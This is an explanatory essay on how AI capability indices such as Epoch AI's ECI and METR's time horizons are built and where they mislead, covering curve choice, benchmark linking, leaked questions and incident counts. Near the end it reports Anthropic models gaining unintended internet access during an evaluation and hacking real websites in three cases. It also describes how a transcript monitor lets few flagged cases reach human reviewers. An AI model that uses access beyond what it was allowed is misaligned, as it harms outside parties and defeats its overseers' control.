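Even when an index has a clear unit, equal steps can still differ in importance. A fall from 1,000 animals to 500 and a fall from 10 to 5 count the same in the Living Planet Index, but the second population is much closer to extinction.

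### How the choice of curve sets the spacing

The spacing of ECI scores depends on the link function, which is a logistic curve. One alternative is a clipped linear curve, on which the score rises in a straight line until it reaches 100% and then stays there. The table compares the two for a benchmark with a discrimination of 0.1, with both curves equally steep at a score of 50%:

| Rise in benchmark score | Capability gain, logistic curve | Capability gain, clipped linear curve |
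|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 4.1 points | 4.0 points |
| 80% to 90% | 8.1 points | 4.0 points |
| 90% to 98% | 16.9 points | 3.2 points |

The curves nearly agree in the middle, but the last few percentage points count about five times as much on the logistic curve.

Neither the logistic curve nor the clipped linear one clearly fits the data better. Ho and colleagues fitted both to their 2025 data and got an R² of 0.864 for the logistic curve and 0.868 for the clipped linear one. The logistic curve did better on two other criteria for choosing between statistical models, and the researchers concluded that both curves performed about equally well on data left out of the fit.

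Intelligence tests have a similar problem. Test makers convert people's ranks into scores that follow a bell curve, so the gap between IQs of 85 and 100 equals the gap between 130 and 145 by convention, not because anyone has measured both gaps.

### If each benchmark has its own curve

A more serious objection is that the ECI assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape. The fit only shifts each curve to match the benchmark's difficulty and stretches it to match the benchmark's discrimination. Without this assumption, the scores give only the order of the models.

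Suppose three models have capabilities of 130, 140 and 150, and a benchmark's curve predicts scores of 20%, 50% and 80% for them. We could relabel the middle model 135 and redraw the curve so that it passes through 50% at 135. The predicted scores would stay the same, but the first gap would shrink from 10 points to 5 and the second would grow from 10 to 15. If we are allowed to redraw every benchmark's curve this way, no benchmark result can show which labels are right.

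The general version fits on one line. If g is a benchmark's curve and f is any function that keeps the models in order, then:

g(C) = g(f⁻¹(f(C)))

So f(C) measures capability just as well as C does, provided we replace each curve g(x) with g(f⁻¹(x)). Mokken scaling, a method from psychology, assumes only that scores rise with ability, so it can rank people but can't measure the distances between them.

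We have good reason to doubt that all benchmarks share one shape. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions have a difficulty of 120 and half have a difficulty of 160, all with a discrimination of 0.2. A model at 130 would score 44% and a model at 150 would score 56%, since both would get most of the easy half right and little of the hard half. A single logistic curve that matched the benchmark near its two ends would make the rise from 44% to 56% look like a gain of about 5 points instead of 20.

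Other benchmarks would correct some of this error, and the logistic curve fits many benchmarks reasonably well. In the 2025 data, the average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. But many benchmarks have too few scores to distinguish a logistic curve from a slightly different one.

### How much this could change the trend

Using another common curve instead of the logistic, but still the same one for every benchmark, should have little effect on the broad picture. Replacing each model's ECI with its rank among all the models would also give a similar graph, because ECI and rank have a correlation of about 0.97. This correlation is only weak evidence for the spacing between scores, since any fairly evenly spread scores would correlate strongly with their ranks. But it means the general rise doesn't depend on the exact curve. Small gaps,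 such as the one between o3 and o3-pro, are much less secure.

A break in the trend is also hard to produce by changing the scale. If we replace C with f(C), the rate of progress becomes:

new rate = f′(C) × old rate

Here f′(C) is the number of new points that one old point is worth at capability C. If f is smooth, f′(C) is almost the same just before and just after a break, so rescaling multiplies the rates on either side by nearly the same number. Epoch AI's fitted rates of 6.4 and 14.2 points a year would still differ by a factor of about 2.2 at the break. Progress would be steady only if a point just above the break were worth less than half as much as a point just below it. A smooth change of scale can't do that, though a sudden change in the benchmarks might.

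Averages over longer periods are less reliable. If the true value of a point gradually halved between GPT-4's score of 126 and Claude Fable 5's score of 162, the later average rate would be about 1.6 times the earlier one instead of 2.2 times. The break would remain, but progress would have slowed by about 40% between the arrival of reasoning models and Claude Fable 5.

Oddly shaped benchmark curves would distort the trend like this only if their shapes changed steadily as benchmarks got harder. Oddities unrelated to difficulty would mostly add noise. A steady change is possible, but nobody has shown that it happens.

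The ECI therefore seems to be between an ordinal scale and an interval scale. It can show that progress became clearly faster around the time reasoning models arrived, but not whether the rate rose by a factor of 1.9 or 2, even if every score were exact.

### A straight line and an exponential from the same models

On graphs, the ECI of the best models has risen in a fairly straight line since September 2024, while their METR time horizons have shot upward. Both graphs show largely the same progress on different vertical axes.

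METR's formula uses the logarithm of the time horizon in place of capability. If that logarithm rises by the same amount every month, the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

METR's tasks also range from seconds to many hours, with a similar number of tasks in each doubling of length. Each time the length of task a model can handle doubles, the model therefore solves roughly the same number of additional tasks. Solving another 6% of the tasks corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon, so steady gains in the raw score become exponential growth in the time horizon when it is measured in hours.

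Ho and colleagues estimated the relationship between the two measures on their 2025 scale:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65, so the formula gives a horizon of 181 minutes, compared with METR's figure of about 137. The researchers fitted the line to about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. Its R² of 0.85 was well above the median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data.

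Epoch AI's original figure of about 5 ECI points per doubling of the time horizon may now be too high. METR (2026) found that time horizons doubled every 109 days since 2024 on its old set of tasks and every 89 days on its new one. At 14.2 ECI points a year, a doubling corresponds to 4.2 points on the old tasks and 3.5 on the new ones.

### From Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6

Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, has one of 719 minutes. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire time horizon, so if capability were proportional to minutes, AI would have advanced further in those ten weeks than in its whole history up to Opus 4.5.

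The ECI gives a more believable picture. Epoch AI's scores for the two models are 150.0 and 155.0, and GPT-4, with a time horizon of about 5.4 minutes, scored 126.2. The table compares the step between the two Opus models with the 32 months of progress before it:

| Scale | GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | Second gain as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, minutes | 288 | 426 | 148% |
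| Time horizon, doublings | 5.8 | 1.3 | 22% |
| ECI, points | 23.8 | 5.0 | 21% |

The ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon agree closely, but this is partly luck, since the uncertainty in the two ECI scores allows a gap of anywhere from about 2 to 8 points.

The size of the step also depends on the success rate used, so it has no single correct value even on a logarithmic scale. At an 80% success rate instead of 50%, Opus 4.6's time horizon is only about 1.4 times as long as Opus 4.5's, or half a doubling. In METR's formula, the ratio changes with the success rate when one model's chance of success falls more gradually than the other's as tasks get longer.

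Plotting minutes also makes errors at the top of the scale look larger. METR first put Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered it to 719 minutes, or about 12 hours, after correcting a mistake in how it fitted the curve. The correction of two and a half hours was about half of Opus 4.5's time horizon, but only about a quarter of a doubling.

### The case for measuring in hours

Human working time has a true zero and a familiar unit. A two-hour task takes twice as long as a one-hour task, whichever statistical curve is used. Employers also pay for work by the hour, so the length of tasks a model can do may be a better guide to its economic value than an abstract score.

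METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential curve fitted the horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, so the exponential trend isn't simply a result of plotting the data on a logarithmic axis, either. METR also found similar exponential trends outside software, although the horizons differed in length.

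Hours measure how long tasks take people, but they don't necessarily measure a model's ability. Someone may need five minutes for an easy crossword and fifty for a hard one, yet we wouldn't say that the hard one takes ten times as much ability. If each small increase in difficulty multiplies the time people need, steady growth in a model's ability will produce exponential growth in its time horizon. Ability itself could instead be growing exponentially. The horizons would be the same in both cases, so we can't use them to determine which is true.

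The time a task takes also depends on who does it. METR hires skilled professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times. They are new to the project, and someone who already knew the code would often be faster. If METR instead timed people who were twice as fast on every task, all the time horizons would halve.

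Length is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for AI. GPT-5's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds about half the time, is just over two hours. But on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Adding up shorter tasks doesn't make a longer one, either. METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

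The differences between kinds of work are much larger. METR found that time horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although price should roughly reflect the hours of work involved. A report of a time horizon should therefore describe the tasks used to measure it.

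The unit is also becoming harder to use. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

The logarithm of the time horizon is a better measure of acceleration than the horizon in hours. If horizons double every 89 days, the number of hours gained per month also doubles every 89 days, so progress measured in hours would seem to speed up even though the underlying trend hasn't changed. A shorter doubling time is a much better sign that the trend has changed.

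### Epoch AI's case for its scale

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory going from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as going from 140 to 150. In the formula, this means that each ECI point multiplies a model's odds on a given benchmark by the same factor, e^α, anywhere on the scale. The odds are the expected share of the benchmark that the model gets right divided by the share it gets wrong. Ten points multiply them by about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI.

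That regularity holds if the logistic curve is right, and chess ratings rely on a similar one. Being better at chess largely means winning more games, but being better at mathematics isn't quite the same as doing better on mathematics questions. Equal gains in the odds therefore needn't be equal gains in the ability we care about.

The best support for the scale comes from comparisons with measures outside the index. Ho and colleagues fitted their statistical model without using AI models' release dates or training compute. Yet estimated capability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute and with the logarithm of the time horizon. Scientists came to trust temperature scales in a similar way. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that matched at two fixed points gave different readings in between, and scientists needed other measurements and a theory of heat to decide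 which scale to use.

The evidence for the ECI is much thinner. In three families of Meta's models, the results imply that ten times as much training compute raised capability by different amounts:

| Family | Gain from ten times the compute, 2025 scale |
|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.41 units |
| Llama 2 | 0.46 units |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.28 units |

Llama 3.1 is the most capable of the three families and gained the least. Extra compute may have helped it less, or one index point may represent more progress higher up the scale. The difference could also be noise, since each family has only a few models, and Ho and colleagues had no clear explanation for it.

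People's impressions of progress don't match the scale well. Many people were more impressed by the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 than by the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but on the 2025 scale the first step is about 0.6 units and the second about 1.0. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second step feel smaller, and that the estimates for the oldest models are less reliable. Both explanations are plausible, and they make it hard to use people's impressions to test whether points are equal across the scale.

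Epoch AI makes the narrower claim that other things we care about may not rise in a straight line with the ECI, even if the index itself is linear. Davidson (2026) gives a possible example in *Updates from METR report*, arguing that a moderate recent rise in the ECI brought a big increase in how much useful research work AI could do. If so, AI's effect on the pace of research could grow rapidly while the index rises steadily.

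## What happens when benchmarks are added and retired

Suppose an index consists of one benchmark, on which the best model scores 90%. The publisher adds a harder benchmark, and the same model scores 20%. The average falls to 55%, although the model hasn't changed. If the publisher then retires the first benchmark, the average falls to 20%.

The usual solution is to test every model on the new set of benchmarks and recalculate past values, but this only works while the old models are available. When METR revised its time horizon tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Developers had withdrawn some of the others, and very old ones such as GPT-2 would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools.

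The new time horizons generally fell within the uncertainty intervals of the old ones, but the revision shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. That raises the implied growth over a year from tenfold to 17-fold. METR changed its testing software in the same update, so the new tasks may not account for all of the change.

### Populations that enter and leave the Living Planet Index

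The LPI avoids the simple version of this problem because it compares each population only with its own past. Adding the first count from a pond with 20 frogs to a database of 1,000-animal herds does not change the index, since there is no earlier frog count to compare it with.

A subtler problem remains if declining and stable populations join the database at different times. Suppose that populations in logged forests shrink by 4% a year throughout, and populations elsewhere stay level. At first, only 20% of the monitored populations live in logged forests. Later, biologists set up more surveys there, and the share rises to 80%:

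| Share of populations in logged forests | Yearly fall in the index |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 3.2% |

The decline seems to have become four times as fast, although every population is changing at the same rate as before. The LPI's weights would correct this only if the forest populations belonged to a different animal group or region from the others.

Populations that drop out can also bias the index. If biologists stop counting a population once it becomes rare, its final losses never enter the data and the index falls too little. If they stop once a threatened population has recovered enough to look safe, the index misses any later gains.

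One check is to recalculate the index using only populations that biologists counted throughout the period. This keeps the set of populations constant but, like removing sparse series, leaves data mostly from well-monitored temperate countries.

### Linking old benchmarks to new ones

The ECI links old and new benchmarks through models evaluated on both, so a later model evaluated only on the new ones can still get a score on the same scale.

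A link is only as good as the scores behind it. Suppose scores near 50% typically differ from the expected score by 10 percentage points, and both benchmarks have a discrimination of 0.1. One ECI point then changes the expected score by 2.5 percentage points, so each score has a typical error of 4 ECI points. A link needs two scores, which makes its error 4 × √2 = 5.7 points. More linking models reduce the error, as long as their errors are independent:

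| Models that took both benchmarks | Error if both scores are near 50% | Error if the old score is near 97% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 points | 12.4 points |
| 4 | 2.8 points | 6.2 points |
| 16 | 1.4 points | 3.1 points |

The last column matters because developers often move to a new benchmark when the old one is nearly saturated. By then, it is hard to estimate precisely how difficult the old benchmark was from the best models' scores.

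A bad link shifts the score of every model on one side of it by the same amount. With a single linking model, an error of 5.7 points would look like almost five months of progress, or of decline, at the current rate. If all developers switched benchmarks on the same day, the error would appear as a jump and leave the rates before and after it unchanged. In practice they switch over many months, so the error spreads out and can look like a temporary change in the rate of progress.

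The ECI has many overlapping benchmarks, so one bad link usually has little effect. The oldest and newest tests overlap less. Epoch AI takes scores for 14 of its 59 benchmarks from developers' own reports. Almost all of these are older tests of language, common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics, such as HellaSwag and GSM8K, and they are far too easy for current frontier models. The fit has to connect them to a recent benchmark such as FrontierCode through tests of intermediate difficulty, and each step adds some error.

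Avoiding double counting can also remove the direct link between two versions of a benchmark. Epoch AI drops a model's old FrontierMath score when the model has a new one, so no model in the fit has scores on both versions. The estimate of their relative difficulty therefore depends on the other benchmarks.

Educational researchers have the same problem when they combine tests for different school years into one scale, which they call vertical scaling. The method they choose can make children's progress appear to speed up or slow down with age. These researchers may have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, whereas the ECI has 59 benchmarks and 264 models, with most of the possible scores missing.

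### Tests that follow the models

Adding more links between old and new benchmarks can't correct for a change in what the benchmarks measure. A benchmark is most useful when the best models can almost do its tasks, so designers choose tasks that are slightly too hard for current models. The content of an AI index therefore tends to follow whatever developers are working on.

In 2024, many new benchmarks appeared, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. OpenAI released the first reasoning models the same year, and they were especially good at these tasks. Some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 could therefore come from the change in benchmarks.

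Suppose an index measures only two skills. Reasoning improves by a constant 16 points a year and general knowledge by a constant 4. If reasoning has 30% of the weight, the index rises by 0.3 × 16 + 0.7 × 4 = 7.6 points a year. If new benchmarks raise reasoning's weight to 60%, the index rises by 11.2 points a year, almost 50% faster, although neither skill has sped up.

The size of this effect has a limit. As long as neither skill gets worse, the ratio of the new rate to the old one can't exceed the ratio of the new weight to the old weight:

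new rate / old rate ≤ new weight of the faster skill / its old weight

In the example, the limit is 60 / 30 = 2, and the index would reach it only if general knowledge weren't improving at all. Epoch AI's later rate was 2.2 times the earlier one. For a change in weights to explain the whole increase, the weight of reasoning would have to have more than doubled while the other skills improved little or not at all. That seems unlikely, although a smaller contribution is quite plausible. The limit applies to the steady rates before and after the change. During the change, models that are better at reasoning than at other things also get a one-time boost.

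### What higher discrimination could mean

The main evidence that the tests changed is that benchmarks released since 2024 have about 1.5 times the average discrimination of earlier ones. We would expect this if the new benchmarks mostly tested skills that separate reasoning models from other models. Scores on them would rise steeply as reasoning models arrived, and the fit would attribute part of the rise to the models' capability and part to the benchmarks' discrimination.

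The formula accounts for discrimination, so higher discrimination doesn't by itself make the index rise too fast. On a benchmark with twice the discrimination, the same rise in score counts for half as many ECI points. But the index becomes biased if the fit underestimates how much discrimination has increased. Epoch AI's method discourages extreme values, and its fit gives newer benchmarks 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones. Without this restraint, the ratio is about 2.

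If 2 is the right figure, the index overstates gains on the newer benchmarks by about a third. In the worst case, where the early trend depends only on old benchmarks and the later trend only on new ones, correcting this would reduce the acceleration from 2.2 times to about 1.7 times. This calculation is rough because refitting the index would also change the models' scores, but it suggests that some acceleration would remain.

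The higher discrimination could instead mean that the index understates how much progress has sped up. Discrimination measures how much a score changes per ECI point, so it would also be higher if each point near the top of the scale represented more progress than a point lower down. The discriminations alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### The seam in METR's task set

METR's time horizons also sped up in 2024, but this may not be independent confirmation, because the two measures may share a fault. METR combined several collections of tasks into one. About a quarter of the tasks are Software Atomic Actions, single steps that take a person seconds. Most of the rest are longer projects that require many steps. The share of all tasks that the best models completed rose steadily to about 25%, then began to rise faster. The change came roughly when models had mastered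 the short tasks and begun to complete the longer ones.

Long tasks should separate models more sharply because errors accumulate. If a task has ten steps and a model must get all of them right, its chance of success is the tenth power of its chance on one step:

| Success on each step | Success on a ten-step task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A small rise in the success rate on single steps, from 90% to 95%, produces a large rise on the ten-step task. Steady progress on single steps could therefore make the score rise faster once long tasks begin to determine it.

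METR's fit also gives an odd result that this would explain. If we change Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes, its time horizon falls by about 25%. METR fits one curve to each model's results, and failures on easy tasks make the curve flatter. Counting them as successes makes it steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. A single curve cannot closely fit both short tasks, on which success changes slowly with length, and long tasks, on which it changes quickly.

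The ECI and METR's time horizons could both have started rising faster in 2024 for the same reason. Each combines easier tests with harder ones that distinguish reasoning models more sharply, and frontier models reached the harder tests in both at about the same time. If so, their agreement would be weaker evidence of an acceleration than it seems.

Whether this is a fault is debatable, though. A model that gets 95% of steps right can complete many more ten-step projects than one that gets 90% right. The acceleration is real for someone who needs whole projects done, and is spurious only as a measure of skill at each step.

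### Where a longer task is hardly any harder

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested directly whether each doubling of task length is an equal step in difficulty for AI. They reanalyzed the results of 26 AI models on 228 of METR's tasks. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human working time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve that could rise at different speeds but never fall:

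chance of success = σ(ability − β × difficulty), where difficulty = f(log₂ t) + task effects

Here t is the time a person needs, f is the flexible curve, and β controls how much difficulty matters. The task effects allow some tasks, and some families of similar tasks, to be harder than their length suggests. The researchers fitted the curve repeatedly, each time leaving out a fifth of the data, and found that it predicted the omitted results better than the straight line did.

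The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a 30-minute task was barely harder for AI than a 2-minute task. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The flat stretch probably exaggerates the start of the 2024 acceleration. In the data described earlier, no model had a time horizon above 8.6 minutes by April 2024, so the next rise, up to 30 minutes, needed little extra ability. But the flat stretch can't explain why time horizons kept growing quickly afterward, because each doubling beyond 30 minutes required a larger gain in ability than a doubling within the stretch.

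The lull after GPT-4 also fell within the flat stretch. Time horizons barely grew in the year when they should have been easiest to extend, which suggests that progress on these tasks really was slow before it sped up. Nguyen and Fithian found the same broad pattern of exponential growth in time horizons without using release dates in the fit.

### Evidence that progress really did speed up

GPT-4.5 is a useful check on how much the new benchmarks distorted the ECI. It isn't a reasoning model, but OpenAI released it in February 2025, after many of those benchmarks had appeared, so it should have benefited too if they had simply stretched the scale. Instead, the best non-reasoning models stayed on a much slower trend than reasoning models. This makes a general stretching of the scale unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a shift toward tests that favour reasoning models.

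Epoch AI's mathematics index is a partial check on that possibility. It covers only one subject, so a shift from general knowledge to mathematics can't affect it. Epoch AI also fitted it to individual questions, giving each its own difficulty and discrimination. The index still showed an acceleration.

But the change in tests could have happened within mathematics as well. Of the benchmarks Epoch AI used for the mathematics index, only MATH Level 5 came out before 2024, and its discrimination is 30% to 40% lower than that of the later ones. The acceleration in this index also looks a little smaller than in the ECI, which would fit a smaller change in the tests. That comparison is by eye, however, and someone who expected the pattern could easily find it.

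WeirdML showed no acceleration, which is consistent with both explanations. It is a single benchmark with fairly low discrimination, so there was no switch from one set of tests to another. Developers also may not have trained their models for its unusual conditions.

Epoch AI also warns against attributing the acceleration to reasoning alone. Within a few months, developers began letting models use much more computing power per question and relying more heavily on reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts. These changes happened too close together to separate their effects using the benchmark data.

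AI progress probably sped up in 2024, especially in mathematics and coding, and the tests probably made the change look somewhat larger than it was. To measure how much larger, someone would have to give models from before and after 2024 the same broad set of tests, including many that don't favour reasoning models.

### Leaked questions

A benchmark can also become easier for models after its release. Once its questions and answers are online, they can end up in the training data for new models. A model may then reproduce an answer without being able to solve the problem.

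If a model would normally score s, and it has memorized the answers to a share L of the questions, its expected score becomes:

s + L(1 − s)

It gains only on the questions it would otherwise have got wrong. The table shows the effect on the capability we would infer from one benchmark with a discrimination of 0.1:

| Normal score | Gain if 10% of answers leak | Gain if 30% of answers leak |
|---|---|---|
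| 10% | 7.5 ECI points | 16.6 ECI points |
| 50% | 2.0 points | 6.2 points |
| 90% | 1.2 points | 3.9 points |

Leaks therefore do the most damage on hard benchmarks, which also best distinguish frontier models. Averaging over many benchmarks reduces this damage. If a model has 20 equally informative scores and only one benchmark leaks, a gain of 6.2 points on that benchmark raises the model's ECI by about 0.3.

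The error from a leaked benchmark can persist after the benchmark is retired. Suppose leaked answers raise a model's score on an old benchmark from 50% to 65%, and that model is the only link to a new benchmark that hasn't leaked. The model seems 6.2 points more capable than it is, so its score on the new benchmark makes that benchmark seem 6.2 points harder than it is. Every later model that takes only the new benchmark is then rated 6.2 points too high. Other linking models would reduce the error, unless the same leak had also raised their scores.

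Replacing public questions with private ones makes leaks less likely. An earlier comparison of benchmarks found that open models lagged further behind closed ones on tests with private questions than on tests with public ones. Leaked answers could cause this gap, but so could ordinary training on problems that resemble the public questions.

### Training for the kind of task on the test

Training on similar problems isn't cheating, and the resulting skills may be real. A student who practises algebra gets better at algebra, even if the practice questions resemble the exam. But if the exam covers only algebra, the student's marks will overstate their overall improvement in mathematics.

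Developers concentrate on mathematics and programming because they can automatically reward a model for correct answers. Benchmark designers also like such tasks because automatic grading is cheap and consistent. Naam argues that this selects for clear-cut tasks over the messier ones found in real work. Training and tests can therefore favour the same tasks even if no developer looks at a benchmark.

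Recent results suggest that progress is uneven. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But on a more open-ended research task, Mythos 5 misjudged which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most.

METR saw the same contrast in its November 2026 update, which includes tasks that depend on judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

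These results show that models are weaker at judgement than at coding, but not that their judgement is improving more slowly, because a model can be far behind people at a task and still be catching up quickly. METR would need to give the same tasks to older models to compare the rates of improvement.

### When the hard tasks run out

Benchmarks that are too easy cause a different problem at the top of the scale. Most of the tasks behind METR's original time horizons took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report*. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the January revision increased the number of tasks estimated to take eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

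The larger task set was nearly too easy within weeks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is a bit less than half the estimate, while the upper end is 5.5 times as long. METR had enough tasks of a few hours to rule out a much shorter time horizon, but too few very long ones to rule out a much longer one.

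The human times for long tasks are also less reliable. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR used an expert's estimate instead of a measured time for 29% of its tasks, and Cotra adds that such estimates are more common among the long ones. An error confined to long tasks would mostly affect the newest models and could change the trend. If METR's experts guessed twice the true time for the longest tasks, the leading models' horizons could be up to twice their true length. With a doubling time of four months, that would look like four extra months of progress.

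The experts could also guess too low. METR's usual averages leave out people who worked for hours and failed. When ErnestScribbler accounted for these failed attempts, time horizons rose by 28–47%.

By June 2026, METR could no longer put an upper limit on the best model's abilities through testing alone. It tried 38 of its hardest software tasks on Claude Mythos 5 and concluded that it would need more hard tasks to find the limit. METR judged the results consistent with roughly normal progress, partly because of additional information from Anthropic.

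METR relied even more on other evidence for the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It based this judgement mainly on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview. One strong result on a hard task can show that a model has improved, but it can't be used to place the model precisely on a trend line.

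The November update by Kinniment and colleagues extended the scale again. Newsroom America reports that the update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original set, as well as tasks that were more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

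The doubling time is about 110 days, compared with the 89 days METR calculated in January. Progress may have slowed since then, but the two estimates also use different tasks and cover different models. To separate these explanations, METR would have to calculate the doubling time for the same models on both sets of tasks. The old set is too easy for the newest models, so the comparison would have to leave them out.

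## Indices of AI risk and incidents

Capability indices measure what AI models can do, not how much harm they cause. People usually try to track harm by counting reported incidents, averaging experts' grades of AI companies, or treating a rise in capability as a warning sign. All of these methods can produce spurious trends, even though none of them multiplies yearly changes together as the LPI does.

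### How incident databases find their cases

The AI Incident Database, which launched in 2020, relies on people to submit news articles and other public reports of harm, or near harm, involving AI systems. Anyone can submit a report. Editors decide whether it qualifies and group all reports about the same event into a single incident.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which automatically scans the news for articles about harm from AI and groups those about the same event. The monitor also includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm.

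The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor give very different totals. Stanford University's yearly *AI Index Report* counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023, and 362 for 2025. The OECD's monitor lists several hundred cases a month.

Part of the difference comes from what counts as one case. If a chatbot gives the same dangerous advice to 1,000 people, that could count as one incident or 1,000. The AI Incident Database records near-identical cases as variants of an existing incident, so its count can stay flat while the number of victims grows.

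Each method can also show false growth for its own reasons. Suppose the software wrongly flags 1% of articles about AI as incidents. With 20,000 articles a month it produces 200 false incidents, and with 60,000 it produces 600, even if AI does no more harm than before. A database run by editors is less prone to this error, but its count depends on how many hours the editors have. People also submit incidents years after they happen, so the count for the newest year starts out too low.

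### What a rise in reports can mean

The number of reports is the product of three things:

reports = use × harmful events per use × share of events reported

Very different changes can therefore produce the same rise:

| What happened | Use | Harmful events per use | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people use AI | × 3 | Same | Same | × 3 |
| Journalists pay more attention | Same | Same | × 3 | × 3 |
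| AI systems become more dangerous | Same | × 3 | Same | × 3 |
| AI systems become safer, but use and attention grow | × 3 | ÷ 2 | × 2 | × 3 |

If reports of harmful events double while use of AI triples, reports per use fall by a third. Whether AI has become safer to use still depends on how the share of harmful events that get reported has changed. If that share doubled, harmful events per use fell by two thirds. If it halved, perhaps because such events were no longer newsworthy, harmful events per use rose by a third.

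Stanford's numbers imply about 149 AI incidents in 2023, and the yearly count had grown 2.4-fold by 2025. Weekly ChatGPT users grew eightfold over roughly the same period, from the 100 million OpenAI reported in November 2023 to the 800 million it reported in October 2025. Incidents per weekly ChatGPT user therefore fell by about 70%.

Dividing the number of incidents by ChatGPT use gives only a rough guide to risk, because many incidents have nothing to do with ChatGPT. The victim of a deepfake scam may never have used AI, and for self-driving cars the obvious denominator is miles driven. The right measure also depends on the question. Someone choosing a chatbot wants to know the risk per use, but a government that has to help the victims needs the total, which can rise even as each use becomes safer.

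Ecologists have a method for estimating how much they have missed. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many of the marked ones turn up in a second catch. Two incident databases could serve as the two catches:

estimated total = (cases in A × cases in B) / cases in both

If one database has 200 cases, the other has 300, and 60 are in both, the estimated total is 1,000, although the databases contain only 440 different cases between them. This estimate assumes that appearing in one database doesn't make a case more likely to appear in the other. Both databases rely on the news, so a famous case is likely to be in both and an obscure one in neither, which would make the estimate too low.

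### When better detection raises the count

A surge in disclosed software vulnerabilities shows how much a count can rise when detection improves. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organizations disclosed around 1,500 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the release of Claude Mythos Preview.

Anthropic had announced in April that the model could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and that partners were already using it to find and fix bugs. The timing fits Epoch AI's conclusion that AI appears to be finding vulnerabilities at scale, and programmers are very unlikely to have started writing several times as many serious bugs within two months.

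The software may have become safer even as the number of disclosed bugs rose. Suppose it contains 10,000 hidden bugs and researchers find 4% of them in a month. They disclose 400 and leave 9,600 undiscovered. With a better tool, they find 15%, disclose 1,500 and leave 8,500. If the owners fix the disclosed bugs, attackers have fewer left to exploit after the month with more disclosures.

If nobody adds new bugs, the count falls to 1,275 the next month and 1,084 the month after, because fewer bugs remain. Someone who reads the count as a measure of danger would wrongly infer a crisis followed by a recovery, when the software was improving throughout.

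However, attackers can use similar tools, and they can learn from a disclosure where to look on machines that nobody has updated. The danger depends on who finds a bug first and how quickly the software's developer fixes it, and the number of disclosures measures neither. A better series would record how long each bug had existed, to distinguish newly found old bugs from new ones.

AI companies' records of their own incidents depend on detection too. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes how Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during an evaluation, and hacked real websites in three cases. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past records. A graph of these incidents by date of discovery would show none before the review and three at the time of the review.

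The number of human reviewers can also limit how many incidents are counted. According to Globaia, a group that makes data visualizations, each week an automated monitor at Anthropic flags about 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work, and about 50 reach a human reviewer. If misbehaviour doubled, the reviewers would still read about 50, so the number of confirmed cases might barely change.

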